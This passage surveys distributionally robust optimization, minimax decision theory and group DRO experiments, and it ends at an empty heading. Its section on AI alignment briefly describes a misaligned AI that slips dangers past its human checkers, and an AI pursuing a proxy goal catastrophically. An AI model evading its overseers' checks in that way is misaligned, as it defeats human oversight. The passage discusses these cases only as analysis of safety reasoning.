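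A model chosen by optimization needs a stronger guarantee than one fixed in advance, because optimization can select a model that performs well on the training data by chance. Suppose the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%. Then, with at least that probability, every model's true risk is at most its worst-case risk, which is the maximum over the set. This bound also holds for the chosen model, however complex the class it came from.

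Making the set large enough to contain the true distribution can be difficult. An f-divergence ball around the training data never contains a continuous distribution, because it allows no probability outside the observed points. A Wasserstein ball can contain one, but when the data have *d* > 2 dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or about a million times as much for d = 20. For linear models, a radius of order 1/√n is enough, because they depend on the data only through a one-dimensional projection. More refined proofs for other models also reach 1/√n by bounding the error of the losses directly, without requiring the set to contain the true distribution.

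None of these results helps when the distribution itself changes between training and use. A hospital that plans to apply a model to patients in another country can't learn from its own records how different those patients will be. The radius is then an assumption about the size of that difference, and it should not shrink as the hospital collects more records.

### Upweighting what robust statistics discards

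A robust statistician might trim the worst fifth of the same ten losses, which leaves an average of 1. The table compares the weights that trimming gives the losses with those that DRO assigns.

| Criterion | Weight on each loss of 1 | Weight on the 5 | Weight on the 9 | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ERM) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.2 |
| Pearson DRO, r = 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.233 | 3.48 |
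| CVaR of the worst fifth | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 7 |
| Trimming the worst fifth | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Trimming also optimizes over a set of distributions, but it takes the best case where DRO would take the worst. If no weight may exceed 0.125, reweighting can give an average loss as low as 1, which is the trimmed average, or as high as (6 + 5 + 9)/8 = 2.5, which is the loss DRO would use.

Suppose the example with a loss of 9 is mislabeled, and its loss would be 1 with the right label. Correcting the label lowers the average by 0.8, from 2.2 to 1.4, but lowers the CVaR by 4, from 7 to 3. Training a model to reduce the CVaR would put half of the weight on fitting the wrong label.

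One compromise is to trim a little before applying DRO, though the trimmed example may be a rare case rather than a mistake. Dropping the largest loss and averaging the worst fifth of the other nine examples gives (5 + 0.8 × 1)/1.8 ≈ 3.2.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas review several more elaborate combinations and propose two checks for them. A combined method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift between training and use, and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination. They find that many existing methods fail at least one check. Some enlarge the ambiguity set until it covers the contamination, which in effect treats bad training data as a change in the test data and can give guarantees that get worse as the dimension grows.

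Their own method starts from the result that Wasserstein DRO amounts to a norm penalty for models that use a weighted sum of the inputs and have a convex loss of limited steepness. They then rewrite the average loss with the help of convex conjugates:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_{y_i}(w\cdot x_i) \;=\; \max_{\beta}\;\Big\{\, w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\beta_i x_i\Big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell^*_{y_i}(\beta_i)\Big\}.$$

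For given multipliers β, the parameters *w* depend on the data only through the mean of the vectors βᵢxᵢ, which robust estimators such as the filter can estimate from corrupted data. The algorithm alternates between updating *w* with a robust estimate of this mean and updating β with the raw data. It needs on the order of *d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The remaining √ε error grows with the length of the best parameter vector, the spread of the inputs and the steepness of the loss.

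The theorem treats contamination and shift separately, but it provides no way to distinguish them in a dataset. If a real group of users supplies less than a fraction ε of the examples and their inputs lie far from the rest, a filter may remove those examples as outliers. The norm penalty then protects the model against moderate shifts away from the remaining users' data, which may have little in common with the removed group's.

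### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

DRO can also leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied f-divergence DRO for classifiers, which users typically judge by their error rate, so the loss on each example is either 0 or 1. An adversary who reweights single examples will shift weight to the errors, and gains equally from each one. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate, whether the errors are spread evenly or all fall on one minority, and it increases with the ordinary rate until it reaches 100%. With a Pearson radius of 0.25, a classifier with 10% errors has a worst case of 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 25%, and one with 20% errors has a worst case of 40%. Ranking classifiers by their worst case gives the same order as ranking them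 by their average.

Training uses a smoother loss than the error rate, such as the cross-entropy, but this helps less than one might hope. Hu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a model class that contains every function, DRO with the common classification losses still yields the best classifier for the training distribution. For limited data and any differentiable model with a single output, including a deep network, they showed that ordinary training with a steeper loss could also converge to any solution that DRO training converges to. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. The resulting classifier is more sensitive to outliers and not reliably better under distribution shift.

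They attributed the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately, and proposed to restrict it to whole groups. With the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius δ, the worst-case risk then becomes

$$R(w) + \sqrt{\delta}\;\sqrt{\sum_{g} p_g\,\big(R_g(w)-R(w)\big)^2},$$

where *p_g* is the share of group *g* in the data and *R_g* is the model's risk on it. The penalty now depends on differences between groups, so it matters where the errors fall. Two classifiers with the same average error rate can have very different worst cases.

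Hu and colleagues ran 12 comparisons with linear models on eight datasets, using classes or subcategories of classes as the groups, and measured the error rate under the worst reweighting of the groups. Ordinary f-divergence DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM in only two comparisons, tied in one and did worse in nine. The group version did better than ERM in 11 of the 12. For example, on a letter-recognition dataset with classes as the groups, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for ordinary DRO and 22.5% for the group version. The average error rose from 14.3% with ERM to 19.3% with the group version, and it rose in all but one of the other comparisons. The group version had an advantage because it was tested on exactly the kind of shift, with the same radius, that it was trained against. But the results do show that ordinary DRO's failure occurs in practice and not only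 in the limit of unlimited data.

The objection applies to classifiers judged by their error rate, but Hu and colleagues note that DRO may give real robustness in regression, where the training loss and the test loss are the same. Instead of using groups, the modeller can also restrict the set of distributions by letting the distribution of inputs change while keeping the probability of each label given the input fixed, although the worst case then no longer has a simple formula.

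### Noisy groups and minimax regret

Restricting the adversary to groups also causes a problem when some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose no model can achieve a loss below 0.9 on group 1 or below 0.1 on group 2. One model has a loss of 0.90 on group 1 and 0.80 on group 2, and another has losses of 0.95 and 0.10. DRO selects the first model because its largest loss is 0.90 instead of 0.95, even though its loss on group 2 is 0.70 higher.

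Słowik and Bottou describe how optimizing for the worst group could harm the others when one group's images come from bad cameras. The loss on that group stays high whatever the model does, so the adversary always chooses it. Training then makes small gains on that group, while performance on all the others can fall to the same level.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply Savage's remedy to distributions. They subtract from each risk the lowest risk that any available model attains on the same distribution, and minimize the largest difference:

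$$\min_w \; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \Big\{ R_P(w) - \min_{w'} R_P(w') \Big\}.$$

In the example, the first model has regrets of 0 and 0.70 and the second has regrets of 0.05 and 0, so the second is better under minimax regret. Agarwal and Zhang also proved a guarantee for learning from *n* training examples. If no distribution in the set makes any example more than *B* times as likely as it was in training, the learned model's largest regret exceeds the smallest attainable value by an amount of order *B*/√*n*. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the excess falls to order *B*/*n*.

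Regret can also choose badly. The table shows another of their examples, with 0.01 in place of a small arbitrary number.

| Model | Risk on distribution 1 | Risk on distribution 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

DRO selects C and minimax regret selects B, although C is far better than B on distribution 2 and almost as good on distribution 1. Agarwal and Zhang consider C arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects B because regret on distribution 1 is measured against model A, which performs very well there but fails completely on distribution 2. Without A, minimax regret would also select C. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best model for each distribution has overfitted to it.

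Computing regret also takes more computation than computing risk, because the modeller has to find the best model for every distribution in the set. For twenty languages, that means twenty additional training runs. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm plays a no-regret learner against an opponent that always gives the best response, and its running time grows with the square of the number of examples. DoReMi, a method for choosing language models' data mixtures, avoids most of this extra computation by comparing against a single reference model instead of the best model for each distribution.

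### DRO as a choice of training mixture

Słowik and Bottou treat ordinary DRO and minimax regret as special cases of one formula, in which the modeller subtracts a calibration term from each group's risk before taking the maximum. Setting every term to zero gives ordinary DRO, and setting each term to the group's best attainable risk gives minimax regret.

They proved that every local solution of such a problem is also a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. If it were not, no weighted average of the groups' gradients would be zero, and a standard geometric argument shows that some small change of the parameters would then lower the risk on every group. That change would also lower the largest risk, so the point could not be a local solution. The result extends to infinite sets of distributions under a mild condition that keeps their probability from escaping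 to infinity.

A slightly extended version of an example from Agarwal and Zhang's paper shows how the mixture depends on the calibration. The numbers in group 1 are always 0.1, and those in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model predicts a single number *t* for both groups under squared loss, so its risks are (t − 0.1)² and (t − 0.5)² + 0.25, where the 0.25 is noise that no prediction can remove. DRO without calibration chooses t = 0.5, the same as ERM on group 2 alone. Minimax regret subtracts the noise and chooses t = 0.3, the result of ERM on equal shares of both groups.

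Conversely, if ERM on some mixture finds a local minimum, that point also solves a DRO problem with suitable calibration terms. The two approaches are therefore equivalent for convex losses, but they can differ for nonconvex losses because a DRO solution may be a stationary point of the mixture's loss without being a minimum. In one of Słowik and Bottou's examples, the DRO solution is a local maximum, so gradient descent on the mixture would move away from it. They suspect this rarely happens in large networks but say a firm conclusion would need more evidence.

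No single dataset is unbiased for every purpose, because the right mixture depends on the loss, the groups and the calibration terms. A developer therefore cannot simply collect unbiased data instead of using DRO. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO moves the difficult decisions into the statement of the problem without resolving them. For adversarial examples, their theorem implies that a robust model would be a stationary point of ordinary training on some distribution of images. Constructing that distribution would require the same precise account of visual similarity that adversarial training lacks.

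For groups, they recommend first training a separate model on each one to find the attainable loss. If the result for some group is unacceptable, DRO cannot help, and the developer should look for better data or a better model. Otherwise, the attainable losses can serve as calibration terms. In their example, a linear classifier trained by ERM is correct on 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority. With DRO, the figures are 83% and 82%. Whether a gain of 24 percentage points for the minority is worth a loss of 14 for the majority depends on the application and the sizes of the groups.

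The equivalence with reweighting also means that optimizing against a set of distributions can have little effect on a large neural network. Once the network's loss is close to zero on every training example, changing the weights of the groups hardly changes the objective. The network's performance on new examples from a small group depends instead on regularization and on which of the many near-perfect solutions the training algorithm reaches.

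## Whether the worst case is the right thing to guard against

Everyone who uses these methods has chosen to give the worst case more weight than the typical one. That choice needs its own justification, and statisticians have argued about it since Wald.

### The argument for minimax

The argument for minimax starts from Wald's point that experimenters rarely know a prior. This alone does not justify minimax, because someone with no idea of the probabilities could also treat all states as equally likely or minimize the largest regret. The argument also needs a reason to fear the worst state more than the others.

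One such reason is that some errors can't be undone. A shop that loses money on one order in ten can recover it on the other nine, but a shop that goes bankrupt has no later orders to recover from. A Bayesian can also account for this by assigning an enormous loss to bankruptcy and multiplying it by the probability of bankruptcy, so irreversible errors favour minimax only if that probability is too uncertain to use.

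An opponent who adapts is a better reason to guard against the worst case. Suppose attackers can send poisoned data through channel 1, where an undetected attack causes a loss of 10, or channel 2, where it causes a loss of 5, and the defender can inspect only one channel at a time. So far, 90% of attacks have come through channel 1. If that continues, always inspecting channel 1 gives an average loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per attack, but an attacker who learns of the policy will switch to channel 2 and raise the loss to 5. The minimax defender chooses at random, inspecting channel 1 two-thirds of the time and channel 2 the rest, and loses an average of 3.33 per attack whatever the attacker does. Compared with always inspecting channel 1, this loses 2.83 more per attack if the attacker doesn't adapt and 1.67 less if the attacker does. Minimax is therefore better only if the attacker has a more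 than 63% chance of adapting.

The defender also has to be able to list the possibilities. The guarantee of 3.33 fails if there is a third channel that nobody thought of. Listing more possibilities protects against such surprises, but it also strengthens the objections to minimax.

### What minimax ignores

Savage's ladder showed that a minimax decision-maker may ignore test results. *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) gives an elementary problem, inferring an answer from several experts, in which the minimax rule can reduce to flipping a coin. This happens, for example, when the question is yes-or-no and each expert's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Experts who are always right when the answer is yes give the same replies as experts who are always wrong when it is no. Any rule that relies on the replies therefore errs more than half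 the time for some combination of true answer and expert accuracies, and only the coin flip avoids this.

A little information about the experts changes the minimax rule. When nothing is known about their accuracy, the rule is to flip a coin, which requires no data and errs half the time however accurate they are. If three independent experts are each known to be right at least 60% of the time, the rule treats them all as exactly 60% accurate and follows the majority, which errs at most 35.2% of the time. If they are in fact 90% accurate, the majority errs 2.8% of the time.

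A single implausible state can also determine the choice. Suppose one option has a loss of 1 in every state except one, where its loss is 101, and another has a loss of 100 in every state. Minimax selects the second option even if the exceptional state has a probability of one in a billion. Minimax regret selects the first, but it would also select the second if the first option's loss in the exceptional state rose above 199.

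### The complete class theorem

Bayesians have a general argument against rules that correspond to no prior. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the classical result for finitely many states and finite losses. Every admissible rule is Bayes, meaning it minimizes average risk under some prior. Conversely, every rule that is Bayes for a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible.

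In the example with losses of 0 and 10 for action A, 8 and 8 for B, and 3 and 9 for C, a fair coin flip between A and B has expected losses of 4 and 9. C dominates it, and no prior makes the coin flip optimal. In the general proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. Because a statistician can mix rules at random, the points form a convex set. If a rule is admissible, no point in this set is better in every state, so a flat surface through the rule's point separates the set from the region of better points. The surface's slopes give a non-negative weight for each state. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a prior under which no other rule has a lower average risk.

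The theorem does not help anyone choose the prior, and admissibility is a weak requirement. An estimator that always answers 7 is admissible for normally distributed readings, because no other estimator has zero risk when the true value is 7. The theorem also does not count against minimax in general, since a minimax rule is usually Bayes for a least favourable prior. In the example, B is both minimax and admissible.

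With infinitely many states, the connection between admissible rules and Bayes rules is weaker. The average of normal readings is admissible in one dimension but is not Bayes for any ordinary prior. It is a limit of Bayes estimates for wider and wider priors, and Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that this limit is inadmissible in three or more dimensions. Duanmu and Roy restore the connection by allowing infinitely small probabilities and by weakening admissibility, so that a rule fails only if another rule beats it by some fixed amount in every state. They prove the same equivalence with ordinary priors if the risks are continuous and the set of states is compact (for real-valued parameters, closed and bounded).

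### Steinhardt's defence and Yudkowsky's reply

The deliberately one-sided essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, uses the weakness of admissibility to argue against Bayesian methods. Steinhardt compares the complete class theorem to a list of all the local optima that does not identify the best one. He would rather have a slightly dominated rule that is close to the best than an admissible rule that is far from it. Minimax at least selects a particular rule with a known property.

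Steinhardt's main example was online learning. A gambler who knows nothing about horses can do nearly as well as the best of a billion advisers, even if an adversary fixes the races. If losses in each race range over one dollar, the Hedge bound shows that about 1,040 races are enough to come within an average of 10 cents a race of the best adviser. The guarantee is useful only if some adviser is good, but Steinhardt thought this assumption was more explicit than the Bayesian assumption that the data came from the prior, and he said the Bayesian assumption rarely holds.

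He also described a problem where the prior is correct but the Bayesian calculations are intractable. The task is to recover a million numbers, all but 100 of which are zero, from 10,000 random weighted sums of them. Least squares with a penalty on the numbers' absolute values recovers them exactly with overwhelming probability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and an advocate of Bayesian reasoning, replied in the comments that Bayesian theory is supposed to explain why algorithms work and need not supply them. He said he would have tried the same penalty. He argued that a critic would have to show that the theory gives wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge to discredit it. He said he understood the complete class theorem least of the standard arguments for Bayes. He relied more on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone with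 consistent preferences between gambles maximizes some expected utility. Steinhardt answered that this theorem, too, only lists the optima.

They also disagreed about guarantees for AI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, until it is powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. He doubted that any guarantee based on past behaviour would cover this case. Steinhardt sketched an online learner that could always ask its programmers for advice, with a small fixed penalty each time, though he admitted that much remained to be worked out. He also conceded that with no assumptions at all, moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe. Assuming that the world is a computer program of limited length barely helps, because for every program there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the learner's next decision and then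 makes that decision disastrous. A Bayesian gives such programs a low prior probability, but Steinhardt thought this ignores the problem.

Yudkowsky's example shows a limit of regret bounds. The Hedge bound is proportional to the largest possible loss in one round. If that loss is a million instead of 1, the bound of 34 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds becomes 34 million, which would allow many catastrophes. Regret bounds are therefore of little use against irreversible errors, even though such errors are one of the main reasons for worst-case reasoning.

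### Reasons for worst-case thinking in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often assume the worst case. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that they do so for several reasons and often confuse these reasons with one another.

Guarding against the worst case makes sense when an opponent is searching for weaknesses. If ten people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a danger they miss, and blocking some of its strategies achieves little. In training, the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those the optimizer might find, because the optimizer doesn't select for danger. If half of the models it might find were safe, the chance of a safe result would be about 50%. Shlegeris wrote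 that he had confused these two situations until the day before.

Researchers may also assume the worst because a solution will then work in easier cases too. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe this is usually true. Effort also matters more in some cases than in others. If the chance of success is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty, extra progress helps most where that chance is 50%, and about 25 times less where it is 1% or 99%. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should prepare for worlds that are better than they expect. Unlikely failures can also add up. If a hundred independent failures each have a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one is 63%.

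Only the searching opponent matches the adversary in minimax. The arguments about how common dangerous models are, where effort matters and how failures add up all use ordinary probabilities, so someone who rejects minimax can accept them.

One commenter under the post thought the worst case is often far simpler to analyse than the average case. Another, who had written a doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, replied that solving a machine learning problem under them is usually impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, a learner that makes no assumptions about how labels relate to inputs cannot guarantee fewer errors than guessing on unseen examples. A third commenter said that low regret in the worst case is still a sensible goal.

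A fourth commenter objected that the theorem makes worst-case optimality too easy to achieve, since even brute-force search is worst-case optimal. The thesis writer answered that people need an acceptable solution and that the minimax solution will usually be unacceptably bad, and the commenter agreed. It is usually easier to find the option with the best worst case than the one with the best average, but harder to meet a fixed standard in the worst case than on average. A model that errs at most 5% of the time on every distribution also errs at most 5% on average, but a model that errs 5% on average may err more often on some distributions. In the experts problem, flipping a coin is optimal in the worst case but would be unacceptable to someone who needed an answer.

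### Restricted Bayes rules

*The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise. The statistician guesses a prior from experience and minimizes the average risk under it, but only among rules whose largest risk exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount.

In the example with actions A, B and C, the minimax loss is 8. Suppose experience suggests the two states are equally likely. The table then shows the best rule for each limit on the largest loss.

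| Limit on the largest loss | Best rule | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Average under the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 8.5 | Half B, half C | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 9 | C | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 9.5 | Half A, half C | 1.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | A | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |

Raising the limit from 8 to 9 reduces the average loss by 2, but raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it by only 1. C is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the guess, but not completely.

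*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes an equivalent problem, minimax over all priors of the form

$$G = (1-\varepsilon)\,G_0 + \varepsilon H,$$

where *G*₀ is the guess, *H* is arbitrary and ε depends on the limit. This is Huber's contamination model, applied to the prior instead of the data. In the example, a limit of 9.5 corresponds to ε = 0.5. The adversary then puts its half of the probability on state 2, which raises that state's probability from 0.5 to 0.75, exactly where A and C are equally good. So even this loose limit implies that the guess deserves only half the weight.

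### Ellsberg's urn

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler generalized this approach in 1989 by allowing any closed convex set of priors. Their decision-maker chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the priors in the set is highest. They derived this rule, called maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences that are weaker than the usual Bayesian ones. The rule reduces to Bayesian decision theory when the set contains a single prior and to minimax when it contains every possible prior.

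The standard test case, described by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences. A yellow ball wins either bet in the second pair, so a Bayesian who thinks red is more likely than black should prefer "red or yellow".

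If a winning bet pays $90 and the set contains every possible mix of balls, the lowest expected payoffs are $30 for red, $0 for black, $30 for "red or yellow" and $60 for "black or yellow". Maxmin expected utility therefore produces the common preferences. It also makes randomization valuable. Black and yellow are each worth $0 alone, but a coin flip between them is worth $30 because it wins a third of the time whatever the mix.

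New information can make this decision-maker reverse a plan. Suppose she chooses "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each prior separately, the probability of red is now at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be 0, so she would like to switch to "red or yellow". Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so she prefers one bet in advance but knows she will regret it in the only case where the choice matters. A Bayesian with a single prior never faces this conflict.

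### Infra-Bayesian learning

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule takes the set of priors as given. Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI alignment, also addresses how an agent could learn such a set from experience. Ordinary learning theory often assumes that one of the learner's models describes the environment exactly. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. An infra-Bayesian model need not describe the unpredictable parts exactly. For example, a household robot might use fixed probabilities for how objects move and only a set of distributions for what people do.

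Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied the idea to bandit problems, and Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended it to a much wider class. Their model *M* assigns to each action *a* a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations *o*. In each round an adversary picks any distribution from the set, perhaps depending on the history. With reward *r* between 0 and 1, an action's value is its worst-case expected reward,

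$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\big[r(a,o)\big].$$

The learner's regret over *T* rounds is *T* times the highest average reward that any action guarantees, minus the learner's expected total reward in the worst environment that the model allows. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives between 0.6 and 0.9 on average. The learner's target is then 0.6 a round, or 600 over 1,000 rounds. If the second action's average is 0.9, a learner that always takes it has an expected total reward of 900. If the class of models also contains a correct one that narrows the second action's range to 0.85 to 0.95, low regret against that model requires a total reward of nearly 850.

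Appel and Kosoy's upper bound on regret depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which roughly measures how much reward a learner can lose to models that its observations barely distinguish from its current beliefs. Their algorithm forms those beliefs with a kind of prediction market in which each model bets against the market's forecasts. A correct model would profit whenever the forecasts were badly wrong, but the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This limits the model's profit, so the total error stays small. With 1,000 models, a measure of this error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market's reward forecasts are too high.

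If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the distance between models, and estimation errors grow more slowly than *T*, the algorithm's regret grows like *T* raised to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The theory therefore determines which problems are learnable in this sense, but not the best rate. For instance, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the distance, the upper bound on regret grows like *T*^(3/4), ignoring estimation errors, and the lower bound like *T*^(1/2).

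For sequential problems in which an adversary influences each change of state, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, up to logarithmic factors. However, their bound increases faster with the number of states. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret.

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, for a narrow class of bandit problems. The actions and outcomes lie in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. A simpler version of their learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents its estimate of these equations. It plays the action with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes the ellipsoid permits, and enlarges the ellipsoid when an average of observed outcomes falls outside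 it. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard.

These guarantees still require the class to contain a correct model that is narrow enough to be useful. A model that permits every distribution is always correct, but if each action could earn zero reward under it, the target reward is zero, which any learner achieves.

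## Worst-group training in overparameterized networks

A classifier can be accurate on average because it has learned a shortcut, such as identifying an animal by the scenery around it. It then fails on the few examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers have tried to prevent this with group DRO, which minimizes the largest risk over a list of groups. This is harder with modern networks because they are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example.

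Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The model has to label the bird. The training set contains these numbers of images:

| | Water background | Land background |
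|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, but misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The test set contains more of these rare combinations, which makes it possible to measure accuracy on them. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

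They also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a sentence that contains such a word and follows from the other.

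### The group DRO algorithm

Each combination of label and background is a group, so Waterbirds has four. The modeller must know the group of every training example, but the model does not see the group when it makes predictions. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight *q_g* for each of the *m* groups and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group *g* uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
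2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply *q_g* by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, multiplied by *q_g*.

Steps 2 and 3 are a Hedge update with the sign reversed, because the adversary gains from high losses. Suppose η is 0.1, the four weights start out equal, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups. After 100 rounds, each group has been sampled about 25 times. Before rescaling, the weight for waterbirds on land has grown by a factor of e^5 and each of the other weights by e^0.25, so waterbirds on land have about 97% of the total weight. Their examples therefore dominate training until the model improves on them.

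An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found it unstable. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the average of the parameters over *T* steps has an expected worst-group risk that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_w^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \ln m\big)}{T}},$$

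where the three constants *B* bound the length of the parameter vector, the length of the gradients and the size of the loss. The factor *m* appears because each step reveals the loss of only one group. The guarantee does not cover neural networks.

### Zero loss on every group

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the two image datasets, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. The table shows the models' test accuracies in per cent.

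| Dataset and training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
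| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every group in the training data. A model with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. The group weights then stop changing, because each update multiplies them by e^0, which is 1. A network could reach zero loss by using the background to classify 4,555 images and memorizing the 240 whose background doesn't match the bird. Its loss would be no higher under either objective than that of a network that had learned to recognize the birds, but memorizing those 240 images would not help it classify a new waterbird on land.

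The CelebA and MultiNLI results match this explanation. On Waterbirds, though, group DRO still gained 17 points with standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues did not account for this gain when they wrote that group DRO brought no improvement.

Stronger regularization keeps the network from fitting every training example, and the objective then determines where it makes errors. The strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping limited the image models to a single pass through the data. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on its worst group fell to 35.7% even on the training images, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%.

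The strongly regularized rows exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the regularization also made ERM worse on the small groups. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. They also included a simpler method that samples equally from all groups, which amounts to giving each group a fixed weight.

| Worst-group accuracy after tuning | ERM | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
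|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, fixed weights achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. The adversary's changing weights made a large difference only on MultiNLI.

The group DRO results in this comparison include an extra adjustment for group size. Models generalize worse on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. In an experiment with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

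The algorithm can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are not exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9% with these groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Why reweighting ends close to ERM

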